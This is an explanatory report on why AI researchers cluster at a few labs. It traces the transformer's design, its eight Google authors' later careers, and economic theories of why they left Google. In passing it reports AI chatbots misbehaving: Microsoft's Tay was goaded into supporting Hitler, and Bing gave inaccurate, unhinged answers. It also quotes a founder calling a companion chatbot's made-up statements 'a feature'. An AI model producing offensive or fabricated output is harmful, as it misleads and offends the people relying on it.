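# Why AI Talent Clusters Around a Few Firms: The Transformer's Authors, Google, and the Labs That Followed

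## What is a transformer, and who built the first one?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences such as sentences. Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the program, called parameters, until its outputs are close to what its developers want. Eight researchers introduced the transformer in a June 2017 paper on machine translation, which came out of their work at Google. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are based on it. All eight researchers have since left Google, most of them to found companies.

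Their departures are part of a wider pattern in which a small number of employers compete for the people who know how to build the most capable AI systems, and those people often move between them. The employers are mostly frontier labs, organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Some, like OpenAI and Anthropic, are young companies, while Google is an incumbent, a large and long-established firm. All of them depend on compute, the chips and machine time needed to train and run models. Explaining why researchers cluster in so few places requires working out how much of a lab's strength comes from what its people know and how much comes from its chips and money. The transformer is a useful first case because Google employed the inventors, owned the chips, and then published the design for anyone to read.

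### How attention works

Before 2017, the best translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier words. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, explained the weakness of this approach with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". "Bank" could mean a financial institution or the edge of the water, and the reader can't tell which until "river", four words later. A recurrent network has to process every word in between to connect the two, and it is harder to train the network to make connections that take more steps.

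A transformer makes the connection in one step, through an operation called attention. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and compares the vector for "bank" with the vector for every word in the sentence. Each comparison produces a score, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average information from all the words into a new vector for "bank".

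Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out the small words, that "river" scores 3, "bank" itself 2, "crossing" 1 and "arrived" 0. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into weights, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives "river" a weight of 0.64, "bank" 0.24, "crossing" 0.09 and "arrived" 0.03. Nearly two thirds of the new vector for "bank" comes from "river", so the later stages of the network work with a vector that represents a riverbank. The network computes these weights using parameters it learned in training.

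Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per word. The network multiplies each word's vector by three sets of learned parameters to get a "query" (a row of Q), a "key" (a row of K) and a "value" (a row of V). Multiplying the query for "bank" by the key for "river", number by number, and adding up the results gives the raw score. The network then averages the values, using weights based on these scores. dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Long keys tend to produce very large scores, which put almost all the weight on one word and leave training with hardly any signal to learn from, so "Attention Is All You Need" divides the scores by the square root of dₖ.

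The 2017 model ran eight of these comparisons side by side in each layer, called multi-head attention, because a single average blurs together different kinds of relation between words. Comparing every word with every other ignores word order, so the researchers added to each word's vector a pattern of numbers that marks its position. In the half of the network that writes the translation, they blocked each word from drawing on later ones, which forces the model to predict the next word from the preceding text. Language models now learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of writing.

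### Why firms with more chips gained more

During training the program already has the full text, so a transformer can compare all the words at the same time, while a recurrent network has to finish word 19 before it can start on word 20. The transformer has to do a lot of arithmetic, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, from 900 for a sentence of 30 words to nine million for a text of 3,000. But the comparisons are simple multiplications that do not depend on one another, and graphics chips, which engineers first designed for computer games, do that kind of work very fast. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, says giant language models became feasible because the design suited these chips. A developer with more chips could train a bigger model on more text in the same time.

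The original experiments were small enough that a university group could have afforded them. Vaswani and colleagues trained the base model for twelve hours and a larger one for three and a half days, both on a single machine with eight graphics chips. The larger model scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a scale that measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations. That was about two points better than any earlier system, and the researchers estimated that training the model took less than a third of the compute used to reach the previous best score.

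The transformer's advantage at larger sizes came later. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and comparing how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, they estimated a gap of about 77 times at 2017 levels of training compute, and 352 times for an early-style transformer at 2023 levels.

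Only the smaller figures are measurements. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the researchers concede that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's results. Earlier studies they cite disagree about whether a change of design can alter the trend at all. So the figure of 352 is not very reliable, but the direction of the trend matters a good deal. If the gap does widen with scale, the same published idea was worth far more to a company with many data centres, such as Google, than to a graduate student.

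### The eight authors

In 2017, Google's AI researchers worked in several organisations with overlapping interests. Google Research had teams across computer science, some of them close to products such as Search and Translate. Google Brain, a newer group within Google Research, specialised in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, was a separate subsidiary with its own research programme. Google merged it with Brain in 2023. None of the transformer's authors worked at DeepMind, though its researchers had built ByteNet, one of the rival translation systems that the transformer beat.

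The authors listed their names in random order and marked everyone as an equal contributor. A footnote describes in unusual detail who did what. The table combines that footnote with the affiliations on the paper and career details from *Transformers*, a 2023 Financial Times feature for which seven of the eight authors gave interviews.

| Author | Position in 2017 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ashish Vaswani | Research scientist, Google Brain | Designed and built the first transformer models with Polosukhin; worked on every aspect of the project |
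| Noam Shazeer | Veteran engineer, Google Brain; first joined Google in 2000 | Proposed the scaled scoring formula, multi-head attention and the method of marking word positions; worked on nearly every detail |
| Niki Parmar | Software engineer, Google Research | Designed, built, tuned and tested a large number of variants |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Software engineer, Google Research | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to test the idea |
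| Llion Jones | Software engineer, Google Research | Wrote the initial code; tried new variants; worked on efficient running and on visualisations |
| Aidan Gomez | Undergraduate, University of Toronto; intern at Google Brain | With Kaiser, designed and built much of tensor2tensor, the software library that replaced the initial code and sped up the research |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Researcher, Google Brain | Built tensor2tensor with Gomez, whose internship he supervised |
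| Illia Polosukhin | Formerly of Google Research; left in 2017 | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani |

The contributors share equal credit for very different kinds of work. Uszkoreit had the idea, but it was of little use until someone had a working version, and that needed software good enough to test dozens of changes quickly.

The authors give different accounts of how the group formed. According to the Financial Times, Uszkoreit and Vaswani were talking in a hallway in early 2017 about an approach they had been developing with Polosukhin when Shazeer overheard them and offered to help. That conversation turned a loose effort into a collaboration. In the same article, the authors recall that three separate groups, each working on some aspect of attention, decided to combine. Shazeer has elsewhere recalled walking past Kaiser's workspace and overhearing Vaswani and Parmar.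 In that account, the project was well under way when he arrived: Uszkoreit had recruited Polosukhin over lunch in 2016, Vaswani had joined them, the three had written a design document that used the name "Transformers", and the model had already matched the best LSTMs but stopped improving.

Which corridor it was matters far less than whether Shazeer helped start the project or rescued one that had stalled. The footnote fits a rescue better, since it credits Uszkoreit with the proposal and Vaswani and Polosukhin with the first models. The accounts are also memories from six or seven years later, when the paper had made all eight authors famous. They agree that Shazeer wrote his own implementation and that it sharply improved the results. At a 2024 panel hosted by the chip designer NVIDIA, Jones said the team then began removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it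 got better.

In every account, the researchers worked near each other. Google Brain and the language team had offices in neighbouring buildings in Mountain View, California, and Jones remembered Uszkoreit cycling up to his desk and sketching a model on the whiteboard behind it for anyone within earshot.

### What a paper gives a rival, and what it leaves out

Google had given away valuable methods before the transformer. In 2004 two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, described MapReduce, the company's system for spreading one computation over thousands of cheap machines. They did not release the code, but as MacKenzie recounts, they explained enough for outsiders to build a free equivalent, Hadoop. "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, went further, giving the equations, layer sizes, training schedule, hardware and a link to the code.

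What Google published was nearly enough for others to reproduce the transformer. Rush (2018), in *The Annotated Transformer*, rebuilt the model at Harvard within ten months, in 400 lines of code with a commentary on each part. A fuller version in an open toolkit scored 26.9 on English-to-German translation, compared with 27.3 for Google's base model. Rush found the original paper very clearly written but said it had a reputation for being "quite difficult to implement correctly", and singled out the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) as something a reader had to copy exactly. In a workshop version that July, Rush wrote that most papers in the field contain enough detail to replicate, but that good results may still be hard to get.

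The missing part is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and which papers and code do not fully convey. Uszkoreit told the Financial Times that deep learning is never just about the equations, and that putting them onto hardware takes "a giant bag of black magic tricks" that very few people have mastered. Some of this knowledge is about what goes wrong. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that hosts open AI models, says that published reports show only what worked and omit the late-night debugging, the sudden jumps in error and the hidden bugs. Knowing the right settings matters too. Eight years after the paper, when everything about the transformer was public, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale one up with an older training method once they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Other researchers had shown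 that the same method could almost match the modern one, given the right settings.

Judgement about which ideas to try is even harder to write down, and here tacit knowledge is difficult to separate from compute. An improvement that grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers may therefore have to commit a great deal of compute before they can recognise it. Someone who has watched many ideas succeed or fail in very large training runs has seen results that an outsider with eight chips cannot reproduce. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, a June 2026 report on a run of departures, says the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about what to pursue and experience of enormous experiments, and that they attract other scientists. This describes what employers believe they are paying for, but nobody has measured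 how much of a lab's performance it accounts for.

The most famous case of a rival learning from the paper can support either view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the transformer's importance was clear to him the day after the paper appeared. Colleagues were sceptical, but one of them, Alec Radford, began scaling up small transformers on a laptop, and the GPT models followed. MacKenzie rightly presents this as one company making decisive use of what another had published, since OpenAI needed none of the eight authors to begin. But Sutskever already had personal ties to this research. He had worked at Google Brain, and *Attention Is All You Need* cites a paper he wrote there with Łukasz Kaiser.

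## Where did the transformer's authors go?

Two of the eight authors have joined OpenAI. A third works at NVIDIA. According to a 2025 press report, a fourth works at Anthropic. The other four are at companies they helped found. Google rehired one of the eight in 2024, but he left again within two years.

| Author | Left Google | Career since | Evidence for the latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Early 2017 | Co-founded NEAR, 2017 | Conference billing, March 2024 |
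| Aidan Gomez | By 2019 | Co-founded Cohere, 2019; chief executive | Conference billing, March 2024 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | Joined OpenAI, 2021 | Conference billing, March 2024 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, 2021; chief executive | Conference billing, March 2024 |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI (December 2022); NVIDIA from June 2026 | Press reports, June 2026 |
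| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI (December 2022); Anthropic by February 2025 | One press report, February 2025 |
| Noam Shazeer | October 2021; again in June 2026 | Co-founded Character.AI, 2021; Google from 2024; OpenAI from June 2026 | His own announcement, June 2026 |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI, 2023; chief technology officer | Conference billing, March 2024 |

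The evidence for these positions is uneven. Shazeer announced his latest move himself. The only source for Parmar is Fortune (2025), which reported in February of that year that Anthropic had recently hired her. Five entries rely on the job titles VentureBeat listed when seven of the authors appeared together at NVIDIA's conference in March 2024. A founder's departure since then would probably have made the news. A move by Kaiser would be easier to miss because he had no executive post. He was listed as a "member of the technical staff", a title OpenAI gives to most of its researchers.

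### The way out, 2017 to 2023

Polosukhin left Google first, before the paper appeared. Gomez, the intern, started Cohere in Toronto two years later. Five of the eight left in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the public craze for chatbots began, and before most investors had heard of a transformer.

Jones was the last of the eight authors to leave Google. When Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* reported in July 2023 that he was about to leave, the group's start-ups had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors including NVIDIA. Seven of the eight became founders, an unusually high rate for a team of researchers and engineers.

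Some of that rate reflects how easy it was for them to raise money. Kane Hsieh, whose firm had invested in Adept, told Axios that everyone who had been at places like Google Brain "got thrust into the spotlight" and that the most ambitious were taking advantage of it. According to the article, some investors would back people simply because of where they had worked. Sarah Catanzaro, whose firm had backed NEAR, was more cautious and looked for business intuition and self-awareness as well as technical skill. A company founded in those years is good evidence that its founder could raise money on the strength of a famous paper, but much weaker evidence that there was a business to build.

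### What became of the companies

The seven founders started seven companies. Vaswani and Parmar started two together, and the other five started one each. Adept, Essential AI, Character.AI and Cohere set out to train general-purpose models and build products on them. Of these four, only Cohere still does so as an independent company.

Adept worked on agents, programs that carry out office tasks by operating other software. Vaswani and Parmar left early, and Amazon hired most of the remaining team in 2024. The pair's second company, Essential AI, turned to open models, which anyone can download and run. One of its founders said in 2025 that the company would like to be the West's answer to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab famous for strong open models. By then Parmar had gone to Anthropic. NVIDIA hired Essential AI's team, including Vaswani, in June 2026. Axios described this as the expected consolidation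 of start-ups and contrasted it with Shazeer's "genuine" defection from one lab to another the same month.

Nvidia, Vaswani's new employer, is best known for selling chips to the other labs, but it also trains language models. Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the company launched Nemotron 4, its own high-end model, at the start of December.

Shazeer and another Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, which let users create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. In early 2024 the press estimated its value at $5 billion, more than any other author's company. Within months Google had rehired Shazeer and hired part of his team through a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm hires a start-up's key staff and pays to license its technology without buying the company. Character.AI then stopped trying to train leading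 models of its own and made more use of other developers' models.

Google hired Noam Shazeer for the third time in 2024. He had first joined in 2000, left in 2009 and returned in 2012, according to a profile on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reports that after his 2024 return he became a technical lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He left for the third time in June 2026 to join OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began, and that it "only took 10 years".

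Shazeer, who helped design the transformer, now leads OpenAI's research on architectures, the basic designs of neural networks. OpenAI became famous by building on the transformer. In *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, 龙 reported for the financial news site Wallstreetcn that Shazeer's job includes looking for new designs as well as improving the transformer.

Cohere took a different course from the other three, selling its Command family of language models to businesses, along with more specialised models for search and translation. It has never had a mass-market chatbot on the scale of ChatGPT. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives Cohere's 2025 revenue as $240 million and its September 2025 valuation as $7 billion.

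On 16 September 2026 Cohere announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds small language models for businesses and government agencies. The companies had first set out the plan in April. The merged company would keep Cohere's name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Cohere said the deal still needed final approval from regulators.

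The merged company's reported value of $20 billion is more than 80 times what Cohere earned in 2025, which, as Deutscher notes, suggests investors expect the deal to bring a lot of growth. Schwarz Group, a German retailer that already owned part of Aleph Alpha, planned to put in €500 million, and a consortium with support from the Canadian government was reportedly considering another $3 billion. The companies offer what they call "sovereign AI", systems that a government or business can run under its own control and its own country's laws. Cohere seems to have stayed independent partly because some customers and governments want a supplier other than the big American labs, and it can fill that role without having the most capable model.

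The remaining three companies never competed directly with OpenAI or Google. NEAR began as an AI company but soon switched to building a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Its digital tokens had a total market value of about $4 billion in early 2024, which is separate from the value of the company. NEAR has since moved back towards AI, mainly with services for running models privately.

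Inceptive uses neural networks to design RNA molecules for medicines. It relies on the transformer as much as any chatbot company does, but its models work with biological sequences. The press estimated its value at $300 million in early 2024.

Sakana AI, in Tokyo, is harder to classify because much of its work on general language models starts from models that other organisations have trained. Jones founded it with David Ha, another former Google researcher, and it became known for methods inspired by evolution, such as combining existing open models and keeping the combinations that perform best. Investors valued it at about $200 million in early 2024 and about $2.6 billion in November 2025, although it had not trained a large model from scratch.

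### How many came back

The authors were at their most independent around the March 2024 panel, when most of them ran their own companies and NVIDIA described them as "spread across the industry". Less than three years later, half of the eight work for a large firm or a frontier lab.

| Date | At Google | At a company they founded | At another large firm or frontier lab | Number of different employers |
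|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| March 2024 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| December 2026 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The count depends a little on definitions. Cohere's general models are not close to the most capable, so Gomez counts here as a founder and not as an employee of a frontier lab. Without the press report on Parmar, the last row would have three people at large firms or frontier labs and one unknown.

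The eight worked for seven different employers in March 2024 and, as the last column shows, they work for seven now. The one who went back to Google has since left. The kind of employer has changed, though. Shazeer, Vaswani and Parmar gave up running their own companies to join organisations with far more chips and money. Kaiser had joined such an organisation in 2021 without founding a company first.

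All three who returned had founded companies that trained general-purpose models. Of the four founders who tried this, only Gomez still runs his company, while the three whose companies did something else are still at them. This fits the idea that the cost of compute pushes people back towards large organisations, since a start-up has to keep paying for bigger training runs to match the leading labs, but not to design RNA or merge existing models.

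Seven founders is a small sample, though. There are 35 ways to pick three people out of seven, and in four of them all three come from the general-purpose group, so chance alone would produce this pattern about 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because Vaswani and Parmar founded both of their companies together and hardly count as separate cases. Personal reasons could also explain any one of the moves.

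### The authors of BERT, T5 and the Switch Transformer

The eight might also have been unusual because they were famous, and almost any lab or investor would have wanted to hire or fund them. Google published several other influential transformer models in the next few years, and their authors make a useful comparison.

Jacob Devlin, Ming-Wei Chang, Kenton Lee and Kristina Toutanova introduced BERT in 2018. It learned by filling in words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. Google began using it in Search the following year. T5, which nine researchers published in 2019, treated every language task as turning one piece of text into another, so a single model could translate, summarise or answer questions.

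William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer introduced the Switch Transformer in 2021. Some of its layers contained many small networks, called experts, and sent each word or part of a word to only one of them. This let the researchers build a model with more than a trillion parameters without a matching rise in the compute needed to run it. Excluding Shazeer, who also worked on T5, the three papers add 14 people to the original eight.

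The evidence on these people is patchier and consists mostly of press reports, public profiles and the affiliations on later papers. An affiliation shows where someone worked when a paper came out, which may not be where they work in December 2026.

Most of BERT's authors stayed at Google. Chang, Lee and Toutanova were still publishing together there in 2022, four years after BERT. According to press reports, Devlin left for OpenAI in January 2023 and later returned to Google.

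The T5 group scattered more widely. Colin Raffel, its first author, became a professor at the University of North Carolina in 2020 and later moved to the University of Toronto. Michael Matena, a co-author, became one of Raffel's doctoral students in North Carolina. Sharan Narang was at Meta by July 2023, when his name appeared on the paper for Llama 2, the company's open language model. Adam Roberts was still at Google in 2024 and contributed to its Gemma models.

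"Switch Transformers" had three authors, all of whom left Google and later joined OpenAI. Fedus and Zoph joined in 2022, and Shazeer in 2026. Fedus left OpenAI in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, which uses AI to run experiments in physics and chemistry.

Compared with these groups, the original eight look like an extreme case. At least four of the other 14 were still at Google four years after their papers came out, and two went into universities, which none of the eight did. The 14 were also much less likely to found a company. These examples don't give a reliable departure rate, because people who change jobs publicly or keep publishing are the easiest to trace. But they suggest that the departure of all eight wasn't typical of Google's researchers.

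Of the people in this report who left Google for another company's research staff, nearly all went to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic or NVIDIA. A few made very different moves. Zhilin Yang, for example, who co-wrote Transformer-XL, a 2019 version of the design for longer texts, founded the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### Barret Zoph's moves

Zoph has moved repeatedly between the same few companies. He worked at Google Brain until 2022, when he joined OpenAI and came to lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He left in September 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. In January 2026 he rejoined OpenAI. By June, Axios reported, he was leaving again.

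According to Axios, Zoph left Thinking Machines over "alleged misconduct", and his second exit from OpenAI remained unexplained. These last two departures don't support the idea that he went wherever the prospects looked best. A list of job changes doesn't show whether a rival attracted someone or they fell out with their employer.

Such moves also make it look as if more researchers switch labs than actually do. Ten moves between leading labs could involve ten researchers or only three. Zoph alone has joined and left OpenAI twice, and Shazeer has joined and left Google three times, so the net change in each company's staff is zero.

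## Why did they leave Google?

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 because the company would not release the chatbot they had built. Their reason is the best documented of any departure. Others who left complained about slow approvals and layers of management, and several have said little publicly about their reasons. By 2026, Google's AI staff were describing nearly the opposite problem. They said the division was so focused on products that some researchers no longer wanted to work there.

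Most of these explanations came years later, from people who stood to benefit from them. Founders gave theirs while raising money and hiring, and Google gave its own while defending its reputation and, in 2023, fighting an antitrust case. Accounts written at the time deserve more weight, but there are few of them.

### Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas was an engineer at YouTube when he started building a chatbot, first named Meena, as a side project in about 2018. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced it to the public. Meena was a transformer model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations.

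To measure how well Meena talked, the researchers asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people.

The workers were supposed to mark a factually wrong reply as not making sense, but Adiwardana and Luong left a separate measure of factual accuracy for later work. They also wrote that Google was not releasing a demo to outsiders because of safety and bias challenges, though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months. They wrote this almost two years before Shazeer and De Freitas quit, so Google did not invent its safety argument afterwards to explain their departure.

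Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes the argument inside the company. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said the team had asked for a limited release of Meena and that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Shazeer joined the project, and the team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. He and De Freitas pushed to give outside researchers access, add LaMDA to Google Assistant and release a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not approve the demo.

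In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience two recorded conversations with LaMDA, which answered as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. When Shazeer and De Freitas were preparing to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left late that year.

Shazeer explained his departure in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with a partner at a firm that had invested in his start-up, Character.AI. He said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". A less obvious motive was to pay for research with a popular chatbot. Shazeer had concluded that scale mattered more than any clever improvement to the models, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a model without first seeing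 a very valuable use for it.

### Google's case for waiting

Google's leaders had seen Microsoft withdraw a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Google then had AI controversies of its own. In 2018 employees revolted over a military contract. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer, claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He told the Journal that Google had been considering a release that May but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company.

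A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could use safely every day. Events in early 2023 gave that argument some support. Microsoft had to limit its new Bing chatbot after it gave inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers, and Fox Business notes that Microsoft's and Google's previews both contained factual errors. The novelist Robin Sloan, who had tried one of Google's AI experiments, told Fortune (2023) that the technology was impressive enough to raise expectations but then let the user down in "a million little ways".

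Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, gave a more revealing explanation two years later, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* how competitors had got ahead for a time with ideas that Google had first. Dean said the company looked at chatbots "from a search perspective", in which every answer should ideally be right. The models fell far short of that, he said, and also produced offensive content. He said Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful they could be for jobs that nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet.

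By this account, Google's managers had tested the chatbot against the wrong standard. Shazeer avoided the problem by choosing a use in which mistakes mattered less. He told Wang that a chatbot doctor would need great care to avoid false information, but that an AI friend is entertainment, where making things up is "a feature".

### Slow approvals and small ideas

The other authors mostly complained that it was hard to get things done at Google. Llion Jones, who stayed until 2023, said bureaucracy had built up to the point where "I just felt like I couldn't get anything done", according to Silicon UK's *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found ‘Sakana AI’*. Aidan Gomez told the Financial Times that Google wasn't modernising or adopting the new technology. Former staff told a Bloomberg columnist that, at the time of the transformer, ideas needed approval from several layers of management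 (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Google Brain also lacked a clear direction, and many of its researchers focused on their careers and getting their names onto papers.

In a 2024 interview with CNBC, carried by NBC Chicago, Illia Polosukhin called Google's research division "an amazing environment" for learning. He thought its security checks were right, but they made it a poor place for anyone who wanted to get something to users quickly. He also said it made no sense for Google to launch anything that was "not a $1 billion idea".

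The figures support his point. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, so a product that brought in $1 billion would have added about a third of one per cent. A founder can get rich from a business that Google's managers would hardly notice, and so has good reason to build it elsewhere, even if nobody at Google is timid or misjudges the idea.

Some of the authors also chose work far from search and advertising, which faster launch approvals at Google would not have given them. Jakob Uszkoreit went into RNA medicines. Jones and his co-founder David Ha said most companies were building AI as brittle, unchanging structures, and they wanted to try systems that adapt as living things do.

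### The replacement effect

Economists have a standard explanation for why a dominant firm might leave a good invention unused. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the profit from it only replaces profit the monopolist was already making.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 a year from search. A chatbot would bring in 60 a year for whichever firm launched it alone, cost 25 a year to run, and draw away enough users to cut search profits by 40. A newcomer with no search business would end up 35 a year better off by launching it. The search company would make the same 35 from the chatbot but lose 40 from search, leaving it 5 worse off. Although both firms know what the chatbot is worth, only the newcomer has a financial reason to launch it.

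Once the newcomer launches a chatbot, the search company loses its 40 whether or not it launches one too. If its own chatbot would win half the market, it would bring in 30 at a cost of 25, a profit of 5.

| Search company's yearly profit | If it waits | If it launches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival chatbot exists | 100 | 95 |
| A rival chatbot is on the market | 60 | 65 |

The theory therefore predicts a long delay followed by a scramble, which is what happened. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department argued at Google's antitrust trial that the company's hesitation gave way to an internal "code red" once Microsoft's deal with OpenAI became public and Microsoft moved to build ChatGPT into Bing. Google had also been quick to use transformers to improve its existing products, in Translate from 2018 and in Search from 2019.

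Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022, made the same accusation more bluntly in a 2023 Washington Post article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. "It's not that they were cautious," he said, but that they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue. Neither he nor the Justice Department was neutral, since he had launched a rival chatbot that week and the department was trying to win a case.

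An existing business also makes failure more expensive. If a scandal had a one-in-ten chance of costing the search company 50, that risk would take another 5 off the expected value of a launch, while a newcomer would have no search profits to lose. Polosukhin made this point when he said OpenAI had "very little to lose". This worry differs from Arrow's because it applies even to a chatbot that takes no users away from search. Fear of a scandal explains much better than lost advertising why Google was reluctant to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, since a few hundred academics would hardly have affected advertising revenue.

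### When an employee and a manager disagree

In 2010, the economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson offered a different account of spin-offs, new firms founded by people who left an existing firm in the same industry. In their theory, people inside a company come to disagree about the value of an idea. When the disagreement grows large enough, those who believe in the idea leave and pursue it themselves.

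Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot will earn either 100 or nothing and costs 20 to launch. An engineer who has used it every day thinks it has a 50% chance of success, so its expected earnings are 50. The managers think the chance is 10%, which puts expected earnings at 10, so they turn it down. By the engineer's estimate, they have given up an expected profit of 30. Founding a company costs an extra 15, because the engineer has to replace the chips, colleagues and customers that the old employer supplied. The engineer still expects a profit of 15, and leaves. If the managers had agreed about the odds, they would have paid for the launch and could have shared enough of the gain to keep the engineer.

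In this explanation, the company has no old product to protect, and its managers doubt the invention's value. They may even be right, in which case the spin-off fails. In Arrow's explanation, the managers know the invention is valuable but hold back because it would replace an existing product. Evidence of what Google's managers believed about chatbots before November 2022 would distinguish between the two.

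The available testimony favours the explanation that people at Google disagreed about what the technology could do. Dean said Google had not appreciated how useful chatbots could be. Shazeer, who was back at Google by then, told Patel that the company had probably needed to see its competitors' example to realise how much the technology could be worth. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has recalled that around that time Shazeer proposed that executives abandon Google's entire search index and train one huge transformer in its place. Kaiser thought this was ridiculous, and he had no search business to defend, so it was an honest disagreement about the technology.

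The weakness of this evidence is that an executive can more comfortably say "we underestimated it" than "we were protecting our advertising", especially during years of antitrust litigation. Google's scramble after ChatGPT fits both theories, because ChatGPT threatened to take users from Google and also showed its managers how many people wanted a chatbot. Disagreement about the product, made worse by fear of a scandal, is the better-supported explanation for why Shazeer and De Freitas left. The risk to search revenue may well have played a part, but nobody has produced an internal document in which an executive gives it as the reason.

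### The departures that fit neither theory well

Both theories are about someone who takes an idea to management and is turned down. Few of the eight authors clearly match that description.

Gomez was an undergraduate intern, so his time at Google was always going to end, and he had no product for an executive to refuse. His complaint about slow adoption may explain why he founded Cohere two years later instead of applying for a permanent job, but it was not why he left.

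Polosukhin left early in 2017, before the paper was finished. There were no results yet to disagree about, and a translation experiment did not threaten search advertising. He was already preparing to leave while he worked on the transformer, which according to Advisor Perspectives made him more willing than most to take a risk on it. His decision to leave may therefore have helped produce the invention, whereas both theories assume that the invention came first and led to the departures.

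Jones left after the code red, when Google was rushing out chatbots and the incentive to hold back had already reversed, so the replacement effect can't explain his departure. Disagreement explains it somewhat better, since his new company pursued a kind of research he thought others were neglecting. Niki Parmar, who left in 2021, has defended Google's pace, saying it was not crazy for a company with so much at stake to take its time.

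### From too few products to too many

Google's response to ChatGPT created a new group of unhappy researchers. Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. But in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, he told his staff that OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers, and that researchers could now publish their work only after it had become a product.

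Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had laid off that January, described this as a move from peacetime to wartime. In peacetime, a leading company gains from publishing because it helps the whole field grow. Once competitors are fighting over the same customers, the growth of their share also matters. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that many employees welcomed the change and some left because of it. It also reports that others had quit over the previous year for the opposite reason, that Google would not put chatbots into search.

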